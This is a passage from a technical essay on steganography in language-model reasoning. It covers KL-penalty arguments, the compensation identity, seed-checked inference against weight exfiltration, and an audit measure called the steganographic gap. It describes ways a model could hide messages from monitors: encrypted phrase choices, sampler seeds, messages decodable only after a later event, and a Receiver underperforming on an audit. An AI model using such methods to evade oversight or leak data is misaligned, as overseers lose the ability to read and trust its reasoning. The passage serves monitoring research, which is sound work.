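Those figures assume that the hiding imitators make errors. If they could sample from P exactly, the test would flag only 1 per cent of their texts. Without an alarm, the probability of a message would remain at about 2 per cent. An alarm would reduce it to 0.3 per cent, because honest imitators would trigger alarms more often than hiding ones.

The organisation could forbid any departure from P and treat an alarm as a breach of the rule, whatever the text contains. This policy is consistent and doesn't require proof that there is a message. But it penalises honest imitators for their errors and has no effect on a sender with exact access to P.

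### Whether hiding information costs divergence

An argument in the discussion under a forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, seems to contradict all this. It implies that a model can't hide any information without moving away from P. The post is about training a model that writes out its reasoning before answering to do better at a task, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. Language offers many ways to say the same thing, such as "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack". The post's author calls this freedom the "null space" of language and predicts that training will push hidden information into it, where the penalty does not apply.

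A commenter objects that the penalty does apply there. If the original model uses each of two phrases half the time and the trained model always uses one, the distribution has changed, and the KL divergence is one bit.

The commenter's calculation is correct, but a model that always uses the same phrase is not sending a message. To send a bit, it has to use one phrase for 0 and the other for 1. An observer who doesn't know the bit then sees each phrase half the time, as often as the original model would have written it.

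An identity reconciles the two views. Let w(m) be the probability that the sender has message m to send, and let Q_m be the distribution of texts that carry m. The imitated distribution Q is the mixture Σ w(m)·Q_m. Then

Σ w(m)·D(Q_m‖P) = D(Q‖P) + I(M;X).

The last term is the mutual information between the message M and the text X, which is the average number of bits by which the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the message. It equals Σ w(m)·D(Q_m‖Q).

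The proof takes one line. For every text,

log(Q_m/P) = log(Q/P) + log(Q_m/Q),

and averaging over messages and texts gives the three terms of the identity. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) calls it the compensation identity. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) uses the name "golden formula" for computing mutual information through any reference distribution.

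Suppose P gives two phrases with equal probability, and a random bit determines which one the model writes. Q₀ always gives the first phrase and Q₁ always gives the second. Each diverges from P by one bit, so the average divergence is 1 bit, which is the sum of an imitation gap of 0 and mutual information of 1 bit. The commenter calculated the divergence for a single message, but an observer who has only the text sees the mixture of Q₀ and Q₁, which matches P.

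The sound scheme in the weather example has both an imitation gap and a message. To encode a 0, it always writes "sunny", which has a divergence of one bit from P. To encode a 1, it samples from P, which gives the three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the divergence is zero. The average divergence is 0.5 bits, of which 0.189 is the imitation gap and 0.311 is the message.

If the sender encrypts the message, M has to stand for the message and the key together. Someone without the key may learn nothing about the message from the text, even though the text and key together reveal all of it.

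The identity also bears on training with a KL penalty, which normally compares the two models' next-token probabilities in the same context. If the context contains the information to be passed on, and the original model's predictions do not depend on it, the penalty measures the left side of the identity. The divergence is then at least one bit for each bit the model passes on. The commenter was therefore right about the penalty, though training may still favour passing on hidden information if doing so improves the model's score by more than the penalty reduces it.

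The post's author accepted that any change in the distribution changes the divergence, and made two further claims. One was that hiding information adds the least divergence where the original model is uncertain. The identity supports this. If the original model gives two phrases equal probability, hiding a bit in the choice between them adds one bit of divergence. If it gives them probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, using them equally often to send a bit adds 3.3 bits, because the mixture is also 2.3 bits away from P.

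The other claim was that the extra divergence would be hard to distinguish from the divergence that comes with better performance. The identity supports this too, because mutual information does not depend on whether the information is hidden. Openly writing a correct answer that the original model would have missed also increases divergence. The commenter suggested looking at where the two models disagree, since odd grammatical patterns would be more suspicious than words relevant to the task. The author replied that training shifts both kinds of prediction. Neither offered experimental evidence, and the author thought demonstrations or experiments would answer such questions more clearly.

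### Reading the capable model's own probabilities

An observer who can read the capable model's next-token probabilities may see Q_m, the distribution for the particular message m being sent, instead of the mixture over all messages. Suppose the reference model gives each of two phrases a probability of ½, and the capable model gives one of them a probability of nearly one because it is sending a particular bit. The divergence from the reference model is about one bit at that choice, and 20 such choices add up to about 20 bits. An honest imitator with a perfect estimate would give each phrase a probability of ½ every time. Its text would be indistinguishable from the capable model's, but the two models' probabilities would differ from the first such choice onward.

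This advantage exists only when the model's own computation selects the phrase and leaves the sampler almost nothing to decide. In the scheme by Pang and Bai described earlier, the message enters through the sampler, and the model's probabilities stay the same as in ordinary use. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that the sampler can also stay unchanged, because the choice of seed for its random number generator can carry a message. In both cases, an observer who reads the probabilities finds nothing unusual.

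An honest model's probabilities can also be lopsided. A model that is poor at random choices might use an external random number generator to choose between the phrases before writing one. Its next-token probabilities would then be close to one and zero, as they would be if the choice depended on an encrypted message. The identity applies to any hidden variable M, including meaningless random numbers, so an observer can't use it to determine whether the choice meant anything.

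Access to the probabilities therefore helps tell the two cases apart only if an honest imitator would leave its choices to the sampler and the sampler's random numbers are independent of any message. The organisation can enforce the second condition by fixing the random numbers from outside, so that the sampler cannot encode anything.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, apply this idea to a compromised server that tries to smuggle out a model's weights in its replies. A trusted server reruns a random selection of replies with the recorded seeds and checks whether the tokens match. The attacker can exploit only the small numerical variation between honest runs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they estimate that the check would make the theft more than 200 times slower. Their guarantee assumes that the checking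 server is honest, that nobody can secretly alter the logs, and that information can leave only through the replies.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) pools evidence from such comparisons over many tokens. On four models, its test detected every stream of text in which the server had drawn new tokens without using the seed. A mismatch proves only that the server did not produce the prescribed token, so an investigator would still have to find out why.

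Rinberg and colleagues do not claim to stop a model that leaks secrets as part of its intended behaviour. Rerunning such a model with the same seed would reproduce the same text, including the secret. A capable model that selects phrases through its own probabilities falls under this exception. To cover this case, the organisation would also have to inspect those probabilities, or let the seed and the reference model's probabilities determine every token. Under the second option, the capable model would contribute nothing to the text.

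### Observers with limited computing power

The identity treats the encrypted message as truly random, but a short key can't produce that much randomness. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) says researchers turned from perfect security to security against efficient observers because perfect security was hard to achieve. The two can differ enormously in KL divergence.

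Suppose a text contains 1,000 choices between equally likely phrases, so every combination has a probability of 2^(−1,000) under P. The sender encrypts a 1,000-bit message with a 128-bit key and uses the result to make the choices. As in the security game, the observer selects the message herself but does not know the key. There are only 2^128 keys, so at most 2^128 texts are possible, and the entropy of Q is at most 128 bits. The imitation gap is then

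D(Q‖P) = 1,000 − H(Q) ≥ 872 bits.

In Cachin's definition, which swaps the arguments, the divergence is infinite, because P allows texts that no key would produce.

An observer with unlimited computing power could flag a text whenever some key would produce it. This would catch every stegotext, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2^(−872). But trying every key would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second. If the cipher is secure, no efficient test can do appreciably better than guessing. That includes the betting test, because an efficient predictor that made the test's product grow could be used to break the cipher.

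The number of tokens calculated earlier from the divergence is therefore enough only if the observer can compute the relevant probabilities. A small model can detect a gap of 0.01 nats per token that comes from slightly overused words, but it can't detect a gap of nearly one bit per choice that exists only because a key is short.

Reusing the key makes the divergence still larger. If the observer knows the messages in N such texts, the total divergence is at least 1,000·N − 128 bits, because the key's randomness counts only once. Yet a well-designed cipher lets the sender use the same key for many messages.

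*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) describes the practical goal as a "computational zero-KL guarantee". This means that any efficient observer's advantage over guessing is close to zero, though the KL divergence can be hundreds of bits.

Ryabko and Ryabko point out that their stegosystems need a secret key only if the hidden bits can be distinguished from random noise, as ordinary messages can. With truly random bits, the gap in the example would be exactly zero. Without a key, anyone who knew the method could read the bits, but could not tell them from the random choices in an innocent text.

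An observer who can read the capable model's probabilities doesn't have to break the cipher if the model, rather than the sampler, selects the phrases. She sees the probabilities produced by the actual key, which are lopsided at every choice.

### Measuring who benefits from a text

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, proposes a way to look for hidden content without comparing distributions. They argue that the classical approach fails for models' written reasoning because it needs a distribution of benign reasoning. To collect benign examples, a researcher would already have to know which examples hid something, which is what she is trying to find out. Normal reasoning also varies widely between models and training methods, so one model's reasoning may be a poor standard for another's.

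Stipulating that P is a smaller model's output distribution removes the circularity, because a checker can then compute P exactly without knowing what the capable model's honest reasoning looks like. Anwar and colleagues accept that a cover distribution gives a stable standard when something external fixes it. But if the capable model's written reasoning follows P exactly on every problem, it contains correct solutions no more often than the smaller model's does. An organisation that wants better reasoning must allow departures from P and decide which are benign. Stipulating P also doesn't help detect a message hidden by a perfectly secure scheme, which is another of Anwar and colleagues' objections to the classical approach.

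Their alternative starts from the assumption that senders hide information because someone will use it. They compare two agents. The Receiver can decode the hidden content, while the Sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt an auditing task, such as answering a question, with and without the suspect text. The usable information in the text for each agent is the improvement in its best achievable score. The steganographic gap is

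usable information for the Receiver − usable information for the Sentinel.

Dividing this by the Receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap. It is 0 if the Sentinel benefits as much as the Receiver and 1 if the Sentinel does not benefit at all.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained small language models to work out how a coin would land after a series of flips. One model reasoned normally. Another learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model served as the Receiver for its own reasoning.

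| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The gap was large when the Sentinel did not know the code and almost zero when the two agents were the same. The number of codewords the Sentinel lacked did not determine the size of the gap. It lacked two in both of the cases where the gap was 0.29 and 0.70. In a related test, forcing a Sentinel to reason longer about the text reduced the gap, and the Sentinel worked out the code more often.

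These results show that the measure responds to a code, but not that it would catch a careful imitator, because reasoning about coins that keeps mentioning the sun and moon would look odd to almost any reader.

The measure includes the classical one as a special case. Suppose half of all texts carry a message and the auditing task is to identify them. Anwar and colleagues prove that if the Receiver can always identify them and the Sentinel has unlimited computing power, the normalised gap is one minus the total variation between stegotexts and innocent texts. In the weather example, the gap for one token of the sound scheme is ¾ if the innocent texts come from the reference model and 1 if they come from an honest imitator, so it also depends on the baseline.

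The Sentinel and the Receiver are supposed to have similar ability, so using the weaker reference model as the Sentinel would cause errors. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the text has no hidden content and is only a noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer. The Receiver uses the clue to answer correctly 69 per cent of the time, while a Sentinel that can't interpret it stays at 50 per cent, and the difference looks like steganography. The opposite error occurred in their experiments. When they disguised only a few words of a text, a Sentinel with 3 billion parameters benefited more from the text than the Receiver with 14 billion, because the Sentinel had started from a lower score. The gap was negative even though part of the text was in code. They suggest comparing several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with a strong one is better evidence of a code.

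An audit is also limited by its choice of tasks. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a sender can hide something that affects none of them but matters for another task. A hidden message can also be useless until some later event. Suppose the sender wants to pass on a secret bit Y, and a random bit W will become public next month. If the text hides a 1 when Y and W differ and a 0 when they match, decoding it today reveals nothing about Y. Once W is public, the Receiver can recover Y exactly. An audit that leaves out W finds a gap of zero. Anwar and colleagues recommend using many tasks and matching the conditions of real use as closely as possible. They also show that adding tasks can only reduce what a sender can hide.

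They also acknowledge that a Receiver aware of the audit could do badly on purpose. They think this would be harder than in most evaluations, because a Receiver that ignored the text completely would look suspicious, and one that tried to match the Sentinel's score would have to know how capable the Sentinel was.

The auditor needs an agent that can decode the message to apply the measure to a capable model that imitates a weaker one. She may have one if the intended recipient is another copy of the capable model and the key is stored in its weights, but not if a human accomplice holds the key.
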